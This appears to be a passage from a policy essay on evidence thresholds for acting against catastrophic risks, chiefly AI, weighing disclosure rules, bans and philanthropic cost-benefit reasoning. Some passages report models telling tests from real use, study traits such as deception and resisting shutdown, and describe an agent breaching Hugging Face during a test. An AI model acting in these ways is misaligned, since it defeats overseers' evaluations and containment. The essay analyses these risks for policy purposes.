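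Bias can also exaggerate the danger of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and Hiscott notes that companies might overstate the risks so that regulators rely on their advice. Bias is a good reason to pay for independent research, but it doesn't show that the true risk is higher than it looks.

Casper and colleagues' solution starts from a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what companies can make, and *process* rules, which limit how they make it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label. They propose fifteen goals for process rules:

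| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public body | An institute that studies AI risks |
| Records that developers must keep | Registration of models; basic specifications and intended uses; internal risk assessments; outside risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Use of the records | Access for regulators and, with some redactions, the public; comparison of companies' records in court |
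| Other | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and Britain only the first.

A weakness of voluntary record-keeping is that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that investigates a risk can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Requiring every developer to keep the same records would remove the advantage of not looking.

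Casper and colleagues admit that paperwork is a burden, but point out that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. They call the downside of accidentally including too many companies "practically negligible", without estimating it. They also don't show that officials would use the reports. A government could find out by requiring them for two years and checking whether any had changed a decision.

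### Tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone

Industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who made a similar argument about climate change in 1990. They invite readers to guess which quotations are about AI. They also criticize a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had not listed their ties to AI companies. (Several of them have since disclosed such ties.)

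Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, because honest skeptics also ask for more evidence. In 1976, someone who wanted to wait before vaccinating the whole US population against swine flu would have been right.

Smoking is the poorer comparison. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) presents it as a case in which governments acted before scientists understood how smoke causes cancer. But in 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that heavy smokers were at least 20 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer, well above the ratio of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues consider convincing without a trial. The evidence that tobacco companies disputed was about people who had already died, and there is no comparable record of deaths from advanced AI. Tobacco is more useful as a warning about secrecy, because the companies knew more about the danger than they admitted.

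Climate change in the 1980s is a closer match. Scientists had a theory of warming and decades of measurements showing that carbon dioxide was rising, but they hadn't yet clearly detected a human influence on the climate. A government that acted then would have relied on theory and trends, as it would with AI today. But the theory of warming was much better than current theories of AI risk. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Nobody can similarly estimate the harm from a tenfold increase in the computing power behind an AI model.

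Protecting the ozone layer is the most helpful precedent for people who want early restrictions. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans would damage the layer. The United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The government was right to act before anyone had observed the main harm. But laboratories could test the chemical reactions behind the prediction, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes.

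### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit, calls the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and those who wait may leave people unprotected.

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, keeps this framing and makes no policy recommendations. It finds robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence for others comes from theory, modeling and controlled experiments. It judges that current systems cannot yet cause a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use,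 so a test might miss a dangerous ability.

There was also little evidence that companies' safety practices work outside the laboratory. Much of the missing evidence is component evidence, which researchers could collect without waiting for a disaster.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. These companies acted on incomplete evidence, but they were restricting their own products, and a government needs more justification to impose the same safeguards on everyone.

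A government can require incident reports now and decide about bans after reading them, so the choice is less stark than the word "dilemma" suggests.

### Research, disclosure and restriction

People who say that AI policy needs more evidence may be talking about research grants, disclosure rules or limits on development. These differ greatly in cost. Suppose a hazard has some chance of being real and that, if it is, any of the three measures would prevent $100 billion of damage. With made-up costs, the break-even points are:

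| Measure | Cost | Chance of the hazard needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Funding research | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Requiring disclosure | $500 million | 0.5% |
| Restricting development | $50 billion | 50% |

Even if a restriction prevented five times as much damage as a research program, it would need a 10% chance of success to be justified, which is 100 times the chance the research program would need.

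A research grant also costs each taxpayer very little, and the government can stop funding it next year, while a restriction falls heavily on particular companies and on people who would have used their products. A restriction may also be hard to undo if researchers and investors have moved elsewhere in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government owes those affected reasons they could accept, especially when the burdens are large and uneven.

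But companies that release a dangerous model also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they may not have to pay for the harm. The two burdens aren't equal, since a restriction is certain to cost companies money while the danger may not exist. Even so, the cost to companies can't be the only factor in deciding how much evidence to require before making rules.

SB 1047 combined disclosure requirements with a limit on releases, and Newsom applied one standard of evidence to the whole bill in his veto message. A year later, he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. He signed it before the serious incidents of 2026, which suggests that he needed less evidence to require disclosure than to restrict releases.

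People can agree on a restriction early by deciding what evidence would trigger it. Under an *if-then commitment*, a developer has to add certain protections if a model shows a certain ability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, the developer would have to keep terrorists from stealing it. Transformer recommends this as an answer to the demand for evidence, because people who disagree about whether the ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

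If-then commitments depend on tests that can find the ability that triggers them, and a model that recognizes a test may not show that ability. Companies may also break voluntary promises when competitors are about to overtake them. Transformer therefore calls for laws that force companies to make and keep these commitments, but says it is too early to write the exact triggers into law.

### How 2026 changed the evidence

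The most systematic review so far is Uuk, Koivula and colleagues' *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Three of its six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The review covers 19 studies of eight traits that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. For each study, three authors independently rated whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered it fully and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory.

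They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence and is not a probability. Only one study met their standard for a stronger judgment, and it found evidence against one of the traits, a model's awareness of its own situation. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world.

Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous traits, responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test. For example, nobody should let an AI system try to spread across the real internet to see whether it can. They want regulators to adjust their expectations for such risks and keep paying for better tests, without treating the present evidence as cause for alarm. This is a reasonable approach to research funding, but an expensive restriction would still need other support.

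The review covers only models available up to mid-2025. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach is good evidence where the 19 studies were weakest, because it happened to a real company. But it began in an internal test that prompted models to look for advanced ways of hacking, so it is better evidence of how well developers can contain their models than of what a model would do unprompted.

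Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026) reported that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. So nobody can yet estimate the rate of catastrophes from past outcomes.

Lawmakers have mostly responded with disclosure rules. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of American requirements, describes California's reporting law, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028. The Trump administration has favored voluntary safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll from the November elections called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question doesn't measure how many feared a catastrophe,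 since data centers are also unpopular for the power and water they use.

By late November, none of the main federal proposals had become law, but several would let the government block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do this and override state AI laws. A draft circulated by Anthropic would require large developers to test their models, report serious incidents and accept outside reviews, even if no one had proved that a model was dangerous. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

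Anthropic's draft thus sets a much higher bar for restriction than for disclosure. Its rules would cover Anthropic itself and override some state laws. A judge would probably still have to decide how likely a disaster must be before it counts as foreseeable, the question that divided the forecasters in 2022.

A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

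## Why do governments and philanthropic funders set different evidence bars?

Philanthropy has no single evidence bar to compare with the government's. Some private donors funded AI safety research without trials, years before governments set up institutes or drafted rules, while other donors avoid anything that lacks a trial. The best reason for a donor to be stricter than a government is that the donor can often save a life for a few thousand dollars through a well-tested program, whereas a government will spend millions to save one. This is a reason to compare a speculative program with the well-tested one, but the comparison can rest on evidence other than a trial.

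### GiveWell and hits-based giving

GiveWell, founded in 2007, recommends charities to donors who want good evidence that their money helps. Most of its top charities provide cheap health measures in poor countries, such as mosquito nets. According to *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2016), GiveWell looks for programs that researchers have studied rigorously. A top charity must also be cost-effective, open about its work and able to use more money. Some charities produce the evidence themselves, including two that GiveWell evaluated in 2014, which had run randomized trials of their own programs, according to its *Process for Identifying Top Charities*.

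GiveWell adjusts trial results to estimate what a program will achieve, and it relies heavily on judgment to do so. Suppose a trial finds that a program costing $10 per child prevents 5 deaths among every 1,000 children, or one death for every $2,000. If the disease now kills only 60% as many children as it did during the trial, and a fifth fewer families use what they receive, the program will prevent 2.4 deaths per 1,000 children, and the cost per death prevented will rise to about $4,200.

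GiveWell sometimes discounts a trial's result heavily. A trial in Kenya suggested that treating children for intestinal worms raised their incomes many years later. GiveWell has counted only about an eighth of that gain, because other research made such a large effect look doubtful. It still recommended deworming charities for years, since treatment costs so little that even a small chance of the benefit justified the expense. In 2022 it removed them from its list of top charities, for which it wanted more certainty, but left open the possibility of funding them in other ways.

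GiveWell had long used more than one standard. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) describes its top charities as suitable for "casual" donors and sets different criteria for a new project, GiveWell Labs. That project grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Hits-based giving* (2016) that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible gains were large enough. For example, if nine of ten $1 million grants achieve nothing and the other produces benefits worth $50 million, the ten together return $5 for every dollar. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and has since joined the AI company Anthropic, called this approach "in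 some ways" the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy.

This strategy is hard to distinguish from a series of bad bets. If each grant has a one in ten chance of success, there is a 12% chance that 20 in a row will fail. A donor would have to see 29 straight failures before being 95% confident that the true rate was below one in ten. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 for a study of how often such grants succeed. A study like that could work for grants meant to change a law or develop a vaccine, but it couldn't count the catastrophes that grants had prevented.

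Other funders are in between. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and its *2024 Inclusion criteria* (2024) accept "evidence and/or reasoning" that a charity is cost-effective. Nobody seems to have counted how many foundations require trials, but those that do are surely a small minority, since foundations also pay for museums, scholarships and policy research.

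### Carnegie's grants and Nunn-Lugar

The Nunn-Lugar program is the best-known case of foundations helping to prevent a catastrophe. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) says it funded the task force that wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, the study that Ashton Carter presented to senators in November 1991. Carnegie had funded research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million over five years to the Brookings Institution, a think tank whose researchers developed some of the same ideas.

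Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) examined how much the grants contributed. Senator Nunn had to withdraw his first plan for aid to the Soviets. Six days later, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with Nunn and Senator Lugar. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' staff, and two days later he repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. Several senators who had opposed the first plan supported the second, and Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen the Senate change its mind so quickly.

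The failed plan is a poor "control" for the successful one, although Soskis notes that people use it as a kind of control. In those weeks, Nunn also gained a Republican partner and narrowed the proposal, and a series of Soviet officials and analysts came to Washington to ask for help. Nunn had also been worried about the weapons since August, before he saw the study. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the foundations' research, but almost certainly not as fast.

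Delay could have been dangerous while the Soviet Union was collapsing, so speed may have been worth the cost of the grants. When Carnegie started in 1983, it had no outcome evidence and couldn't have known that the collapse would come eight years later. It paid capable people to study an obvious hazard, and they had an answer ready when senators wanted one. But Nunn-Lugar is one famous success, and many grants to study other dangers must have produced reports that no senator read. A donor would need to know how many before treating Nunn-Lugar as typical.

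### Why MacArthur left the field

Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to reduce nuclear risks. It wanted countries to agree by 2030 to stop making highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and to eliminate their stockpiles. It hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to check its progress. The resulting *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) draws on interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of Congress.

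ORS Impact found that the grantees had produced a lot of credible research, kept talks going between hostile governments, and influenced some decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But most of the diplomatic gains were "palliative", meaning they slowed a decline, and private groups could do little when governments weren't interested. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the evaluators concluded that there was no "clear line of sight" from this work to its longer-term goals. The system of treaties and rules that limits nuclear weapons was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015, partly because of the Trump administration's policies.

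MacArthur decided to leave the field after this midpoint review, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. It made more than $30 million in final grants before leaving. The decision makes sense for a foundation that was unlikely to reach the one ambitious goal it had bet on, but it is weak evidence that the grants were wasted. If treaties were going to collapse anyway, slowing the collapse might have been worth $100 million, but the evaluators didn't estimate what would have happened without the grants. They also warned readers not to treat the report as a judgment on the whole nuclear field.

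Other foundations have reached a different conclusion. In April 2025, Carnegie and three other funders started a new nuclear fund with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, compared with almost $18 million a year from MacArthur before it left.

### Duties, public goods, secrets and budgets

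Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and most donors don't. A donor who buys mosquito nets, for example, isn't neglecting a duty to defend the country. The government's duty helps settle who should act, but not how much evidence is enough. Governments also have a duty to prevent car crashes, and if they spend money on a defense that doesn't work, they can't spend it on making roads safer.

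Governments can also supply *public goods*, which benefit everyone, including people who don't pay. Suppose a defense costs $1 billion and is worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. No one would buy it alone, and many people would hope others paid. The government can solve this by taxing everyone about $3. This explains why people don't buy asteroid telescopes to protect themselves, but not why an altruistic donor should want more evidence than a government, because the donor already counts the benefit to strangers.

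Secret information is a better reason for governments and donors to set different bars. Officials may know about a weapons program that they can't discuss, so their evidence may be stronger than what the public sees. But outsiders can't check secret evidence, and it can be wrong, as the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was. In AI, the companies know the most about unreleased models, and a government institute may see some of what they know. A private donor usually sees less than either. The donor could treat government spending as a sign of what the secret evidence shows, but it is a weak sign when ministers also want to help their own AI industry.

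A government with a budget of $7 trillion can also afford to lose $1 billion on a program that fails. A person with $5,000 to give may support only one or two charities, which matters to donors who want to be sure they personally achieved something. But if 1,000 donors each back a different program with a 10% chance of success, they can expect about 100 successes, and a donor who cares about the total has no reason to avoid the risk.

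Small donors also can't afford to investigate. Karnofsky pointed out that Tuna and Moskovitz could spend decades learning about an issue and hire their own staff. Someone giving $5,000 can't sensibly spend $50,000 checking a research proposal, and a published trial is a cheap substitute for that check. Giving to a fund with expert staff solves part of this problem, though the donor still has to decide whether to trust the staff.

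### What else the money could buy

GiveWell's estimates for its best charities have mostly been between $3,000 and $6,000 per death prevented. At $5,000, a donor with $1 million can expect to save about 200 lives. If the donor funds a speculative program instead, those people will probably die. To do better, the program has to save more than 200 lives on average, including the chance that it achieves nothing.

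American agencies will pay about $10 million to save a life, or 2,000 times as much. They mostly protect their own citizens, and a rich country has few chances to save a life at home for $5,000. Consider again a program that costs $1 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance. The table shows how much of the risk it would have to remove to be worth funding, if both funders count everyone's life equally:

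| Deaths in the catastrophe | Government paying $10 million per life | Donor who could save a life for $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | Impossible |
| 200 million | 0.05% | 100% |
| 2 billion | 0.005% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 0.00125% | 2.5% |

In the first row, even a perfect program would save an average of 1,000 lives a year, while the donor's alternative would save 200,000. The government could be right to fund this program and the donor right to refuse, even if they agree completely about the evidence. (The comparison is less reliable for very large sums. Donors give GiveWell's recommended charities a few hundred million dollars a year, and the price of saving a life would probably rise if they gave much more.)

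Donors more often pay for something smaller, such as research. To save more than 200 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today, a $1 million grant would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 40 million. Many supporters of AI safety think a good grant lowers it by far more. But evidence can't confirm such small reductions, and donors tend to choose the proposals with the most impressive estimates.

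Suppose a donor has 100 proposals that would each save 20 lives for $1 million, and one estimate in ten is 100 times too high. About ten proposals will seem to save 2,000 lives, ten times as many as mosquito nets would for the same money. A donor who funds one of those ten will save only 20 lives, far fewer than the nets would have saved. Karnofsky made a similar argument on GiveWell's blog in 2011, five years before he described hits-based giving.

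This is a serious problem for speculative giving, but demanding trials isn't the only solution. Suppose one of the 100 proposals would save 2,000 lives. About 11 proposals, including ten mistaken ones, would look equally good to the donor, and they would save an average of about 200 lives each, the same as nets. If a cheap test ruled out five of the mistaken ones, the average for the remaining six would rise to 350, and the donor should choose one of them over the nets. A donor who insisted on a trial of the final outcome would reject all 11, including the best one.

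Donors can also divide their money. Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz set up, says it funds the most promising work from several perspectives. This limits the damage if one perspective is wrong, but it doesn't determine how much money each should get.

### What voters reward

Governments often lack good reasons for the evidence bars they choose, although the differences so far assume they have them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared votes with federal disaster spending across America's 3,141 counties, except those in Alaska, in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself at different elections and removed nationwide swings, so that a county that always votes Republican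 or often floods wouldn't distort the result.

When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and it averaged $195 million a year, compared with $3.05 billion for relief.

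Healy and Malhotra also estimated how well preparedness worked:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million.
3. The extra 1% of spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.
4. Flood defenses last longer than that. After allowing for interest and wear, the total was about $15 for each dollar.

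Statistical uncertainty in the first step alone puts the total between roughly $3 and $27. Officials also chose which counties got the money, often after a bad disaster, and the following years would usually have been quieter anyway. When Healy and Malhotra allowed for earlier damage and relief, the estimated effect shrank by about a fifth. This evidence is weaker than a trial, but it measures outcomes, and researchers could get it because storms and floods are common.

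Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are "interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) disagree in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. They also found support in actual votes, where ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters like prevention but rarely hear about it, because new levees, unlike floods, usually don't make the news.

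Both explanations could be partly right, and under either one a president gets little credit for preventing a disaster. Governments therefore probably spend too little on preventing ordinary disasters, and their failure to fund a program is only weak evidence that the program is bad. They may neglect worldwide catastrophes for the same reason, though Healy and Malhotra's data can't show that.

### Fear, lobbying and waste

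Vivid disasters can quickly lower a government's evidence bar. California officials were already warning in January 2005 that levees in the Central Valley could fail, but voters didn't approve $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds until 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. Katrina provided little new evidence about the strength of California's levees, so it mostly made a flood easier for voters to imagine. Fear pushed them toward something experts already supported, but after the September 11 attacks it also helped produce airport security measures that were hard to justify.

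This kind of fear fades quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents listed repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern, though the questions differed a little, which may explain some of the drop. A program funded in response to a recent disaster may therefore lose its funding even if the danger hasn't changed.

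Lobbying can also keep a weak program funded, as with the anthrax vaccine in the American stockpile. Contractors have a strong interest in a purchase that costs each taxpayer only a few cents. Politicians have interests too. Healy and Malhotra found that counties got about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. These pressures don't justify a lower evidence bar, and similar ones exist in philanthropy. For example, researchers who live on AI safety grants have reason to describe the danger as serious.

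Officials also face weak penalties for waste, because people are more likely to blame them for failing to prepare for a disaster than for funding a precaution that was never needed. Foundations face even weaker penalties because they have no voters or customers, and a large endowment can support a useless program for decades. MacArthur deserves some credit for paying outsiders to evaluate its plan, which they found wasn't working.

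### Taxes and consent

Officials should justify what they spend because taxpayers, unlike donors, have no choice about paying. Some people would set a higher evidence bar for governments for this reason. But the same reason applies equally to schools, pensions and disaster relief, so it can't support a special demand for trials in catastrophe prevention. Governments also need compulsory taxes to supply public goods.

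Economists can include part of this objection in a cost-benefit analysis. Taxes discourage some useful work and investment, and OMB long advised agencies to assume that each dollar raised costs the economy another 25 cents. A program that spends $1 billion would then need $1.25 billion in benefits. This raises the bar somewhat, but the adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty about most catastrophes.

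Philanthropy is partly public too. An American who deducts a $100 gift at a 24% tax rate pays $24 less in tax, which other people have to make up. Foundations can also influence laws that bind people who never agreed to their plans. Carnegie's grantees helped write the Nunn-Lugar bill, but Congress still had to vote on it, and that vote was a better safeguard than requiring Carnegie to run a trial would have been.

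### Choosing whether to fund AI safety

A donor considering AI safety can't cite a duty to protect the country or secret intelligence, as a government can. But governments' more basic reason for acting without trials also applies to the donor, which is that no trial could measure the final outcome. Pooling money with other donors also makes a high risk of failure easier to accept.

The main reason for a stricter bar is that the same money could save lives cheaply elsewhere. How strong this reason is depends on what the donor would otherwise fund. A donor who would otherwise buy mosquito nets could have saved about 200 lives with each $1 million they spend on AI research instead, and should ask for a good explanation of how the research could save more. The reason is much weaker for a donor who would otherwise give to an opera house, because they give up much less.

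In either case, the donor can ask for tests of parts of the work. A group that trains officials to respond to AI incidents could choose participants by lottery and compare how they and those not chosen perform in an exercise. A group that designs safeguards could pay outsiders to attack them. If research has no part to test yet, the donor can ask who would use the answer and what they would do without it.

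MacArthur's experience suggests that the donor and the grantee should also forecast, before the first grant, what would happen without it. If the donor expects competition between AI companies to weaken their safety practices, the two could write down how much weaker those practices would be in three years. An evaluator could then compare the actual decline with the forecast. This would be a rough substitute for a control group, but without the forecast, a program that had slowed the decline could look like a failure.

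## Would AI safety pass a government cost-benefit test?

A government agency would ask whether the expected benefits of AI safety spending to its own citizens exceed the cost, while a careful donor might compare it with spending on mosquito nets. According to the most detailed published calculation, a $10 billion American program passes the government's test if it lowers the chance of a worldwide AI catastrophe in the next ten years by about 1 in 65,000. That threshold is low if the danger is anywhere near as large as many AI researchers think, but nobody has measured the danger or how much such a program would reduce it.

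### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade.

They then price a package of measures for the United States over ten years:

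| Measures | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defenses in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| Monitoring waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

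To be safe, they round the total up to $400 billion. They assume that the package lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate its value as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people kills at least five in nine. A 0.1-point cut in its probability therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
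2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives ten years from now, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent. Shulman and Thornley think it would more realistically cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The return is then more than 20 to 1, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. They leave out the benefits to people in other countries and the benefits of preventing smaller disasters. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the result hardly depends on future generations.

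### The threshold for AI alone

This result is very little evidence about AI spending, because pandemic measures account for 94% of the itemized cost. If the AI money achieved nothing and the rest of the package still delivered the 0.1 points, the package would pass easily even though taxpayers would lose $10 billion.

The AI share needs its own break-even calculation. Shulman and Thornley don't provide one, but it follows from their figures:

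1. A 0.1-point cut in the risk is worth $646 billion, so a cut of 0.001 points is worth $6.46 billion.
2. Dividing $10 billion by $6.46 billion gives 1.55, so the AI program has to cut the risk by about 0.0015 points.
3. As a probability, that is 0.0000155, or about 1 in 65,000.

For one American, this means paying about $30 to lower the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 116,000.

How hard that is depends on the initial size of the risk. The next table shows three estimates of that risk, each spread evenly over the decades it covers. Two come from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely.

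| Estimate of the AI risk | Chance in one decade | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: 10% in a century | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| Median AI expert: 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 0.4% |
| Median superforecaster: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 3% |
| Lowest risk at which the program can pass | 0.0015% | 100% |

Even the median superforecaster could reasonably support the program, since reducing the risk by 3% for $10 billion doesn't sound very ambitious. But a quarter of the superforecasters put the risk at practically zero, and by their estimates no AI program of this size could pass the test.

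The estimates also cover somewhat different outcomes. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of extinction, which is less likely than a disaster that kills 5 billion people. Ord's 10% covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, including a loss of control that leaves most people alive. Shulman and Thornley therefore probably overstate the deaths when they treat it as the chance of 5 billion deaths.

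### Where the inputs come from

Ord got his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. Both numbers are his own judgment. Shulman and Thornley also cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, but they concede that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded.

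The size of the benefit depends directly on the 0.1-point reduction, not on any of these estimates. Shulman and Thornley support that figure with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds, each consistent with what we know about ours. Preventing a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 is "a low bar", they write, and "it seems plausible to us" that the package meets it. The figure is a reasonable guess, since it amounts to removing about a twentieth of their estimated risk, but the thought experiment adds no evidence for it.

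They are much more careful about money than about effectiveness. Valuing a life at $11.8 million instead of $7 million and using a discount rate of 3% instead of 7% makes the benefits about 2.5 times as large, while the effect of the AI program could easily be 100 times smaller than they hope. Experts don't know much about effectiveness either. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts on which measures looked most promising because the measures' effectiveness "remains uncertain".

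The pandemic measures have better support. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, which implies a chance of about 1% each year. Lowering that chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion. Shulman and Thornley can therefore justify them without predicting anything unprecedented.

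That margin is thin, and it assumes that the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics. The pandemic rate is also very uncertain, because one event in a century is statistically compatible with anything from one every 18 years to one every 4,000. But there is no rate at all for AI disasters.

The gap is wider when the comparison is with NASA's 2003 study of asteroid searches:

| Input | Asteroid search | AI safety |
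|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | Craters and telescope counts | Surveys and personal judgment |
| Deaths | Nuclear blast research for land impacts, assumed percentages for worldwide ones | Assumed to be at least 5 billion |
| Effect of the program | Simulated searches, checked against a working telescope survey | A plausible guess |
| What happens after a warning | Assumed that a spacecraft could deflect the asteroid | Assumed that developers would use the research |
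| Value of a life | $1.6 million for anyone in the world | $7 million for Americans only |
| Discount rate | None beyond inflation | 7% |

Both cases involve some guesswork about deaths and what happens after a warning, but the AI case is much weaker in the first and third rows. The orbiting telescope's benefits roughly matched its cost even on the worst assumptions, whereas the $10 billion could achieve nothing if Shulman and Thornley are wrong about the effect of AI safety work.

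### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a much larger figure. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

The model then asks how much a purely selfish population would spend. If AI has a one-time chance $\delta_0$ of killing everyone, spending changes that chance to

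$$\delta=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi(1-\xi)^{k}\right]$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of the risk that money can remove, $k$ is total spending measured in years of GDP, and $\xi$ is the part of the removable risk that disappears when society spends one full year's GDP. In the baseline $\delta_0$ is 1%, $\varphi$ and $\xi$ are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years.

Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for those ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. In a third of all runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

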